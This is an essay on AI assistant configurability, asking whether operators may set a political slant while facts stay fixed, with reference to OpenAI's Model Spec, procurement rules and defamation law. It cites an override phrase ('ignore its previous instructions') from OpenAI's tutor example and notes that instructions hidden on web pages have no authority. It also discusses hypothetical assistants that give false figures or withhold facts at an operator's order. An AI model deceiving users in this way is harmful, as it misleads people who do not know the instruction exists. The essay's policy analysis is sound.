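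The levels also rank operators above users when their instructions conflict. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a maths tutor to give a schoolchild hints but never the full solution. The child tells the tutor to ignore its previous instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the tutor to keep giving hints, which is sensible for a tutor. But the same ranking means that a visitor to the employers' federation's website can't make its assistant neutral if the federation has told it to argue against a higher minimum wage.

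Text that the assistant finds on a web page has no authority to instruct it. A lobby group shouldn't be able to change other people's assistants by hiding instructions on its site, though an assistant might still use facts from the site.

### An overridable rule against lying

The October 2025 Spec includes something close to a fixed-facts rule, under which the factual content of an answer to an objective question shouldn't vary with the question's phrasing. Someone who asks how many jobs the last wage rise destroyed should get the same figures as someone who asks whether it destroyed any. But an operator can still change the factual content by explicitly overriding the Spec's rule against lying.

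OpenAI defends this arrangement in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It places truthfulness and objectivity at the user level, above matters of style, so that they don't "quietly drift based on vibes". The company argues that requiring users to ask explicitly for "a different factual stance" keeps the change "transparent and legible".

A user who asks for a change knows about it, but when an operator gives the instruction, the person reading the answers may not know. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that users may be unaware of an operator's instructions and may have different goals from the operator.

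Operators sometimes have good reasons to want an assistant to say false things. Someone running a murder-mystery game needs a suspect who lies to the players. A debating coach might want an opponent who uses bad statistics, so that students learn to spot bad evidence. In both cases the users know to expect falsehoods, and a rule against false statements that no operator could override would ruin the product.

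The level applies to the whole rule, so OpenAI gives a campaign group the same power to override it as the person running the murder mystery game. OpenAI could have put the rule against lying at the system level, with an exception for fiction and role-play that the user knows about. That rule would be harder to apply, because a model often can't tell what the user knows, but it would allow the game without letting a campaign group invent a wage figure.

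Even without any instruction, OpenAI doesn't always want a plain answer to a factual question. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI approves the reply that some people believe in her and some don't, because the user might be a parent with a child listening, and a flat "no" would spoil the child's belief. The reply is kind and literally true. But it treats a question of fact as a difference of opinion, much as many survey respondents did with the age of the Earth, and that would be a bad way to answer a question about vaccines.

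In OpenAI's most relevant example, an operator tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action (policies that favour groups that have faced discrimination). OpenAI approves of the assistant taking that side, but notes that the user may not know about the instruction. An opponent of affirmative action can argue honestly, so the operator has overridden only the default of objectivity. The assistant has followed the newspapers' accuracy rule, though a newspaper would have labelled the answer "Opinion".

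OpenAI may have partly addressed this. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version barred operators from making an assistant pose as neutral while it pushed an agenda, and violators could lose access to OpenAI's models. If OpenAI still enforces such a ban, the opponent of affirmative action can advocate openly but can't claim to be impartial. That would stop the worst deceptions, but an assistant could still take a side without disclosing it, as long as it didn't claim to be neutral.

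### What the federation could ask for

Suppose the employers' federation adds to its assistant's instructions over several months.

An operator first asks for short, friendly answers, which affects only style. The operator then tells the assistant to argue against a higher minimum wage. This explicitly overrides the default of objectivity, but the assistant can still get every figure right.

Next, the federation tells the assistant not to bring up the workers who got a raise, and to steer visitors back to job losses if they ask about those workers. OpenAI approves of a similar instruction in its example of a shop called Acme. The shop's assistant must not mention other stores unless a customer does, and must then steer the conversation back to Acme's products. When a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, the assistant declines and offers to describe something similar from Acme.

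Nobody expects a shop to advertise its rivals, so the instruction does little harm there. But visitors to the federation's site might want to know what a wage rise does, and they would hear about only half of its effects. The two columnists who wrote about crime misled their readers in the same way, without stating anything false.

Finally, the federation tells the assistant to say that no worker got a raise. This is an explicit instruction to lie. If the user-level rule were the only one that applied, the assistant could obey.

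Other rules might stop an assistant on a lobby group's website from giving a false wage figure. OpenAI says it won't allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes", and operators also have to follow its usage policies. But somebody would have to decide whether one false figure amounts to manipulation. A ban on lying that operators couldn't override would rule out the false figure whether or not it counted as manipulation.

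IPSO would probably have let a newspaper columnist do everything on this list except the last item. So the federation's first three instructions are no worse than what opinion pages already do. The serious gap in OpenAI's rules concerns plain falsehoods.

### Stricter promises for ChatGPT

OpenAI makes firmer commitments about its own consumer products. In ChatGPT, customisation should never override any principle above the guideline level, which includes truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI also commits to never intentionally using its own system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. These commitments support the promise that changing ChatGPT's settings doesn't change the facts it presents.

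They don't fit the five levels perfectly, because a user can explicitly override a user-level rule. If someone types a standing instruction to describe the Earth as flat, it isn't clear whether this counts as customisation, which can't change the facts, or as an explicit request, which can. OpenAI probably means that a chosen personality or a remembered detail can't change the facts by itself. If so, the July promise has a fairly harmless exception, because the user who made the request knows about it.

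OpenAI's limit on adapting ChatGPT to different countries has a bigger exception for changes needed to comply with the law. ChatGPT could give different answers to the same factual question in two countries if the law in one of them required it. OpenAI commits to being more open when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws.

OpenAI encourages operators who build their own products on its models to make the same commitments, but doesn't require it because the commitments "may not make sense in all cases". It takes the same approach to people who administer ChatGPT for an organisation. An employee could therefore have weaker protection when using ChatGPT on a company account than on a personal one.

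Where the union puts its assistant also matters. The stricter commitments seem to apply to customised versions that outsiders build inside ChatGPT. They don't apply if the union puts the assistant on its own website, though a visitor might see little difference between the two.

OpenAI gives operators this freedom partly because it expects businesses that impose overly restrictive rules on their users to lose out in an open market. This is plausible when an assistant refuses to answer ordinary questions, because people notice and go elsewhere. They are less likely to notice a false wage figure. Some audiences also prefer a falsehood, as Fox's executives feared when their viewers left after the 2020 election.

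OpenAI also points out that people can always use ChatGPT itself. Like Bezos's argument about the internet, this depends on people checking other sources. The argument is somewhat better in OpenAI's case because a visitor can put the same question to ChatGPT in less than a minute, but only visitors who doubt the federation's assistant have a reason to do so.

A stronger defence is that OpenAI shouldn't decide what is true for every business that uses its models. The company makes a similar point about ethics. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry is slight for the number of workers who got a raise, because everyone can check the same official figures. It is much more serious for the claim that the raise destroyed jobs, because economists could reasonably disagree about that.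 If OpenAI imposed one answer on both the union and the federation, it could suppress a view that later turned out to be right.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. In December it added principles for users under 18. In August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about what a model can and can't do.

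In a larger revision on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

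The changes have little effect on the rules on slant. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the old and new texts and finds the levels of authority fundamentally the same. The commitments about ChatGPT haven't changed either, and users can still explicitly override user-level principles. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that operators and users can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it.

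OpenAI illustrates this with a user who said in an earlier conversation, "I'm a committed Democrat," and now asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. In the approved answer, the model explains the decision and reports that supporters think it checks the agencies' power, while critics expect it to weaken expert regulation and cause more lawsuits. In the rejected answer, the model tells the user that the court's "conservative majority just made it much harder for federal agencies to do their jobs".

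The rejected answer isn't clearly false, and most editors would let a liberal columnist write it. OpenAI therefore holds its model to a news reporter's standard until someone asks it to write as a columnist. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the company reasons that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

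OpenAI allows some uses of what a model remembers. In another of its examples, a user comparing job offers has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model can take that into account if it says so and lets the user correct it. The two cases differ because the best job, unlike the effect of a court decision, depends on who is asking.

The Democrat example is an easy case, and thezvi complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A hard case could easily arise if the federation told its assistant only, "You work for the Employers' Federation, which campaigns against a higher minimum wage," and a visitor then asked whether the minimum wage should go up.

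The federation hasn't explicitly asked for a one-sided answer, so the assistant should arguably give both sides. But OpenAI also wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction. In the October 2025 Spec, it approves of a recipe app's assistant declining to discuss sports news, although the operator never mentioned sport. It is also easy to guess what a campaigning organisation wants its assistant to say. As models get better at understanding intentions, they will more often have to choose between doing what the operator obviously wants and waiting for an explicit request.

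Anthropic has a written constitution for its Claude models, and thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules for action.

### Do OpenAI's models follow the rules?

OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT's controls don't change the facts, as if describing how the product already worked. It presents the Spec more carefully, as a target. CNA reports that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version, the company again said its current models didn't fully meet the Spec.

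OpenAI gives several reasons for the shortfall. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so models may not yet be trained to follow it. Training can also accidentally teach a model the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation millions of users will create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. This is a particular concern for one-sided assistants, because a model that has learned to be accurate when it gives neutral explanations might not stay accurate when an operator tells it to win an argument.

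In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the Model Spec's requirements as possible with a small number of examples. The tested model responds to each prompt, and GPT-5 Thinking, whose instructions include the Spec, grades the response. To check the marking guides, OpenAI wrote sample responses, had people label each one as following or breaking the Spec, and looked for cases where the grader disagreed with the label. Staff then worked out whether the guide, the grader or the label was wrong.

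OpenAI reports that its models have improved broadly over time. It attributes a small part of the improvement to having graded older models against rules written after their release.

The tests behind these results measure whether a model follows the Spec, not whether the facts stay fixed. The Spec lets an operator override the rule against lying, so if the federation told its assistant to say that no worker got a raise, and it did, a grader might correctly mark the response as compliant. A model could therefore score very well and still give the federation's visitors a false figure.

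OpenAI was also developing tests for political bias in 2025. It wanted them to reflect the questions people ask ChatGPT, few of which are multiple-choice questions about politics. Such tests are useful for checking the default assistant, but they would be less useful for one whose operator has asked for bias, because a biased result would only show that the assistant was following instructions.

To test whether the facts stay the same across operators, researchers would have to compare the assistants' answers. They could put the same fifty questions about the minimum wage to the union's assistant, the federation's assistant and a third with no instructions, then list every checkable claim in the answers. If the union's assistant gave the number of workers who got a raise as two million and the federation's gave it as one million, at least one figure would be wrong. Researchers could also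 count the true claims that appear in one assistant's answers but not in another's. A developer could reasonably aim to eliminate the contradictions, but some omissions will always remain if operators can choose a side.

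## Whether the newspaper rule fits AI assistants

The case for applying the newspapers' rule to configurable assistants rests on five premises:

1. Newspapers let opinion writers take a side and required them to get their facts right.
2. Newspapers kept to this requirement well enough for it to matter.
3. People can tell fact from opinion well enough to enforce it.
4. Readers can still judge for themselves when they get a labelled, one-sided argument with accurate facts.
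5. Configurable assistants resemble opinion pages in the ways that matter here.

If all five are true, developers should let operators set the slant and hold the facts fixed.

### What the newspaper record supports so far

The written codes support the claim that newspapers allowed slant but required accuracy. However, the New York Times exempted its columnists from the usual checks for years, so the requirement was sometimes looser in practice than as written. Clause 1 of the British code bans misleading material as well as false statements, so a developer who promises only that the facts won't change is promising less than a British newspaper does.

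Nobody knows how well newspapers kept to the accuracy requirement in their columns. Maier's count of uncorrected errors in American dailies didn't separate columns from news. Even if columns often broke the rule, it could still be useful. Mitchell Stirling, for example, got a correction to Boris Johnson's column only because the Telegraph had signed up to a rule that the column broke.

Sorting whole sentences into fact and opinion is hard, since five of the six sentences about buses mixed the two. But the editor only had to find the parts he could look up. That works for a council's spending or the number of workers who got a raise, but not well for whether bus lanes caused ten shops to close. Developers should therefore expect to keep only a fairly narrow set of facts fixed.

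The premise about readers is the weakest. In one survey, half of Americans barely knew the term "op-ed". The two accurate columns about crime would also give their readers opposite ideas of the same city. Someone can judge well enough after reading both columns, but probably not after reading only one.

If assistants were exactly like opinion pages, their accurate but one-sided answers would mislead visitors just as columns mislead readers. Assistants differ from columns in several ways, some of which make the problem worse.

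### A column and a chat

Every Telegraph reader saw the same words in Johnson's column, and Stirling complained the same day. A false sentence in a chat with an AI assistant reaches one person, and if she believes it, there may be nobody else to notice the error.

Union staff can test the federation's assistant by questioning it on the federation's website. They can press it much harder than they could press a columnist, who would soon stop replying. But they see only the answers it gives them, and another visitor who phrases a question differently may get a different answer. If the federation restricts the assistant to logged-in members, the union can't test it at all.

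A column also has a named author, so editors and readers can learn which columnists to distrust. The union's assistant carries the union's name, but nobody at the union wrote its answers, and people there may not know what they were. The same model also writes for the federation, and the developer may replace it next month with one that makes different mistakes.

In this respect a model is more like a news agency, whose copy many papers print. When Mail Online repeated an agency's false story about Dyson, IPSO accepted that the paper had taken enough care but still expected it to correct the error. It seems sensible to treat operators the same way. A union that relies on a well-regarded model hasn't been careless when the model gets a figure wrong, but it should correct the figure once somebody points out the mistake. The comparison also suggests a danger that two assistants built on one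 model could easily make the same mistake, which two columnists seldom do independently.

Correcting an assistant's answer is difficult because a visitor who asked one question about the minimum wage has no reason to come back. A newspaper doesn't know who read a column, but it can print a correction where regular readers will look. An operator whose users have accounts could in principle do better than a newspaper by finding everyone who received a false figure and writing to them. But the operator would have to keep and search people's private conversations, which some users would mind more than a wrong figure.

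Even a user who stays in the same conversation may have trouble. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process in full, and the user may not know which parts it can still use. If someone comes back in the evening to challenge the morning's figure, the model may no longer have access to the morning's answer.

On the other hand, readers can question an assistant, which is its biggest advantage over a printed column. A visitor who reads that a wage rise eliminated 20,000 jobs can ask where the number comes from and how the union would reply. This partly makes up for the lack of an opposing column, but it helps only people who think to ask, and only if the operator lets the assistant answer directly. A campaign group that told its assistant to change the subject, as OpenAI lets a shop do, would remove most of the advantage.

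An operator can also have a program check every answer before the visitor sees it. A program could compare the figures in an answer with official statistics almost at once, whereas a person at the New York Times has to work through each outside contributor's annotated copy. In March 2026, the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed something similar to the annotated copy. The draft contract terms in its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required AI systems that retrieve information to provide direct links to their sources and relevant excerpts from them.

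Automatic checks make mistakes too. Suppose the federation's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month, and 2 percent of them contain a false figure. Suppose also that a program blocks 90 percent of the false answers and 1 percent of the accurate ones. Visitors would get 200 false answers a month instead of 2,000, but the program would also hold back 980 accurate answers.

That is a good trade if the program blocks accurate answers roughly at random. But if it mostly blocks answers that cite a defensible but unusual estimate, it is suppressing a view. The activists in Santa Cruz suspected their opinion editor of something similar. A program would also have difficulty checking a claim like "the raise destroyed jobs", because no official table contains the answer.

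### An audit of forty questions

Since rivals can't read other people's chats, somebody has to look for errors deliberately. Suppose an outside group audits the union's assistant, the federation's assistant and a third assistant that runs on the same model but has no instructions about viewpoint. The auditors ask each assistant the same 40 factual questions about the minimum wage and collect 120 answers.

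They first look for contradictions, meaning statements that can't both be true. The union's and the federation's answers contradict each other on three questions. On one of these, the union's assistant gives 2 million as the number of workers who got a raise, while the federation's gives 1.2 million. Both numbers are official, but the smaller one covers only full-time workers, so the federation's answer is correct only if it includes the word "full-time".

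The auditors should ask the neutral assistant the 40 questions a second time before blaming the slant for any contradictions, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. If the neutral assistant contradicts itself on two questions, three contradictions between the union and the federation are only weak evidence that slant changes the facts.

A clean result would need similar caution. If the auditors had chosen their 40 questions at random and found no contradictions, the true rate of contradictions could still be about 7 percent, since at that rate roughly one such sample in twenty would contain none. All three assistants may also repeat the same wrong figure if the model learned it in training, so the auditors have to compare the answers with the official statistics as well as with each other.

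The auditors need to decide in advance which facts matter so that they can count omissions fairly. For each question, they list one fact that helps the union's case and one that helps the federation's, choosing only true facts that could change a reader's conclusion. They could instead let each side nominate its own 40 facts, which would avoid disputes about the auditors' politics. They then count the facts each assistant leaves out.

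| Assistant | Omitted facts that help the union's case (out of 40) | Omitted facts that help the federation's case (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 3 | 23 |
| Federation | 26 | 4 |
| No viewpoint set | 4 | 4 |

The neutral assistant omits a few facts from each side, probably to keep its answers short, but the federation's assistant omits nearly two thirds of the facts that help the union. The developer could fix all three contradictions and truthfully announce that the facts no longer varied without changing any number in this table.

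The auditors could then ask, after each answer, what the other side would want to add, to test how easily a visitor can get the missing facts. If the federation's assistant supplies 24 of the 26 missing facts, it is a much better source than a one-sided column, at least for people who ask. If it supplies five and changes the subject, the federation is keeping information from people who asked for it.

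A developer could forbid operators from making an assistant withhold a relevant fact from someone who asks for it directly. Operators could still choose which facts their assistants volunteer, and the assistants could still take a side. Newspapers never needed such a rule because readers can't ask a column for more facts.

### Owner, editor and regulator

An audit does little good unless somebody has to act on it, and at a newspaper it is fairly clear who that is. An assistant's operator is the nearest thing to an owner, because it chooses which side the assistant takes. But a newspaper owner like Jeff Bezos works through an editor, who can read a piece and refuse to print it, while usually nobody reads an assistant's answers before they go out. The developer does part of the editor's job in advance by training the model and limiting what operators can ask of it, and the model has to do the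 rest.

OpenAI explains that when a business builds a product on one of its models, the model can't detect whether there is a user separate from the operator. An instruction to argue against a higher minimum wage might come from a student practising for a debate at home, or from a lobby group with 10,000 visitors. The visitors need a label because, unlike the student, they don't know about the instruction. A developer therefore can't rely on the model to add a label only when one is needed, and would have to require operators to put one on the page where people type their questions.

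OpenAI can insert its own messages into a conversation, and operators may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

GSA tried to separate these responsibilities when it revised its draft terms in June 2026. The revised terms define four roles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). One company develops the model and another hosts it. An "integrator" adapts it for a particular use, for example by writing its standing instructions, and a "service provider" delivers the finished product to users. One organisation can presumably fill several roles, and the federation would be both integrator and service provider for its own website. This suggests a reasonable way to divide blame. The developer should fix a false figure that the model learned in training, while the integrator should answer for an instruction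 to lie.

Ordinary assistants do not yet have an equivalent of IPSO. A visitor who thinks the federation's assistant misled her can complain to the operator or the developer. The developer can enforce its usage policies against the operator, but the operator is also its customer. If both reject her complaint, she cannot take it to an independent body whose decisions they have agreed to follow.

### Walters v. OpenAI

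Courts can intervene when a false answer damages someone's reputation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes what appears to be the first lawsuit alleging that a chatbot produced defamatory content. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up.) Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated American radio host and gun rights campaigner, sued OpenAI in 2023. Frederick Riehl, a journalist researching a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington state, had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. ChatGPT falsely told him that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

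Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports her finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

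This reasoning fits Riehl, but it would be a poor rule for everyone else. Tucker Carlson's reputation for exaggerating helped protect Fox, and a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes helped protect OpenAI. If a general warning were always enough, a company could defend a less reliable assistant by warning people more often. IPSO didn't let the Telegraph excuse a false claim about polls by calling Johnson's column comical. Similarly, a developer who promises fixed facts can't excuse a false figure with small print at the bottom of the screen.

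Apart from its warnings, OpenAI had the defence that Walters, as a public figure, had to prove actual malice, and the judge found that he couldn't (Mealey's, *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025)). Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the suit was bogus and reads the decision as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucinations can't have acted with actual malice. The judge also declined to make developers automatically liable for everything their models make up. She was probably right about that, since few companies could afford to offer a chatbot under such a rule. But if Goldman's reading is right, a public figure has almost no remedy against a developer that made some effort to prevent hallucinations, however much harm a false answer does.

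An operator who orders a falsehood is in a weaker position. Suppose the federation instructs its assistant to tell visitors that the union's treasurer steals from members. The instruction would show that the accusation was deliberate, though it wouldn't prove that the federation knew it was false. Dominion had to obtain Fox's internal messages to show what people there were thinking, but the federation would have written down what it wanted the assistant to say.

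One ruling by a state trial judge doesn't bind other courts, and later cases may be decided differently. When Lambert wrote *Defamation in the AI Age*, a suit by Wolf River Electric was still held up over whether a state or federal court should hear it. But even repeated wins for plaintiffs wouldn't help someone who gets a false wage figure, because the figure doesn't defame anyone.

### The order on "woke AI"

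The US government has tried to control slant in the AI systems it buys. On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

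The second principle is neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

So the order does permit some partisan answers. A federal employee can ask a model for the best case against a tax and get only that case. A developer can apparently also build in a slant, provided users can readily find out about it. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. Despite its title, the order is close to the newspapers' rule, because it allows disclosed slant and requires accuracy whether or not an answer is slanted.

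But this disclosure is a weak substitute for a newspaper's label. Trump didn't define "readily accessible", and a link to thirty pages of instructions might qualify even if hardly anyone opened it. The disclosure also goes to the agency buying the model, under guidance that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued that December (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as the acceptable use policy, and may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests.

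If an agency then puts the model on a public website, its purchasing staff may know about a slant while the site's users don't. Vought suggests that agencies may want more documents for public-facing models, but those documents also go to the agency.

The guidance asks vendors only for information and doesn't ban any particular model, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves.

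When GSA drafted its contract terms in March 2026, it copied both principles almost word for word but left out the exception for judgements that users have asked for or can easily discover. Even a contractor that openly disclosed a built-in slant would have broken those terms. GSA turned a rule close to the newspapers' into one requiring plain neutrality, perhaps without meaning to.

The government also has difficulty being neutral, since Trump's only example of an ideological dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). GSA kept the example in March and, as Crowell & Moring note, dropped it in June.

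The Pentagon sent its buyers model contract language for the two principles in October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the official responsible called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The guidance creates something like a complaints procedure. If officials notify a contractor in writing that an output may have broken the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. IPSO took months to reach most of its rulings on columns. But a contractor's response goes to the department, while a newspaper's correction is at least addressed to readers.

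None of this binds the union or the federation. The order covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private marketplace. But the government is such a large customer that developers may build its requirements into the models they sell to everyone.

### Neutrality or free choice

One alternative to the newspaper rule is to require every assistant to be neutral, much as British law requires broadcasters to be impartial. This has the great advantage of dealing with omissions, because a neutral assistant would have to mention both the workers who got a raise and the jobs that a raise might eliminate. Neutrality suits private chats, where there is no opposing column on the next page and a user may not notice a label.

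A neutrality requirement is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. GSA's revised terms prohibit contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgements in a model through methods such as the selection of training data. In August 2026, the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), a trade association whose members sell software to government contractors, objected that every developer selects training data intentionally, so virtually any model could be in breach (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026).

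ACT also complains that GSA needn't disclose how it tests models until it is already ending a contract. ACT's members want these contracts on easy terms, but the complaint is fair, because a developer can't aim for a standard that the government won't describe. ACT also warns that the tests could change with a new administration. A factual measure, such as the number of workers who got a raise, is much harder to redefine after an election.

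Requiring every assistant to be neutral would also forbid some reasonable products. Readers don't expect a union's leaflet to argue the employers' case, and people who visit a union's website for arguments should be able to get them from its assistant.

The case for neutrality is much stronger where people can't go elsewhere. Someone with a question about her benefits can't choose a rival government agency, and an employee may have to use whatever assistant the company has installed. The government therefore has good reason to want neutral assistants in its own offices. Neutrality also suits the default version of a product like ChatGPT, which people consult on all kinds of subjects without having chosen a particular viewpoint. A newspaper's news side is a better model for these assistants than its opinion side.

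The opposite approach is to let operators set the facts as well as the slant and leave people to choose the assistants they trust. Its supporters can point out that letting developers set the facts would give a few companies a power that no newspaper editor had. When one paper got something wrong, another could contradict it. If a developer builds an error into its model, every operator's assistant repeats it, even if the operator knows better. As Toby Young recalled it, the World Health Organisation's first estimate of the Covid death rate was far higher than the figures in the studies that a reader later cited against The Spectator. A developer that had required assistants to use the early figure would have stopped operators from giving the better ones.

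This is a good reason to treat few facts as fixed and to give the source and date of each one. An assistant could then always report the early estimate accurately, as an early estimate, while operators argued about which study to believe. It doesn't justify letting an operator invent a figure that no study supports.

Free choice also assumes that people will leave an assistant that misleads them. After the 2020 election, Fox's executives feared that telling viewers the truth would drive them away. An operator with a partisan audience may face the same pressure. If every operator on a model has to keep the same facts, an honest operator is less likely to lose users, because its competitors can't use that model to offer the falsehood. Those competitors could still switch to a developer without the rule, or modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine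 how it works.
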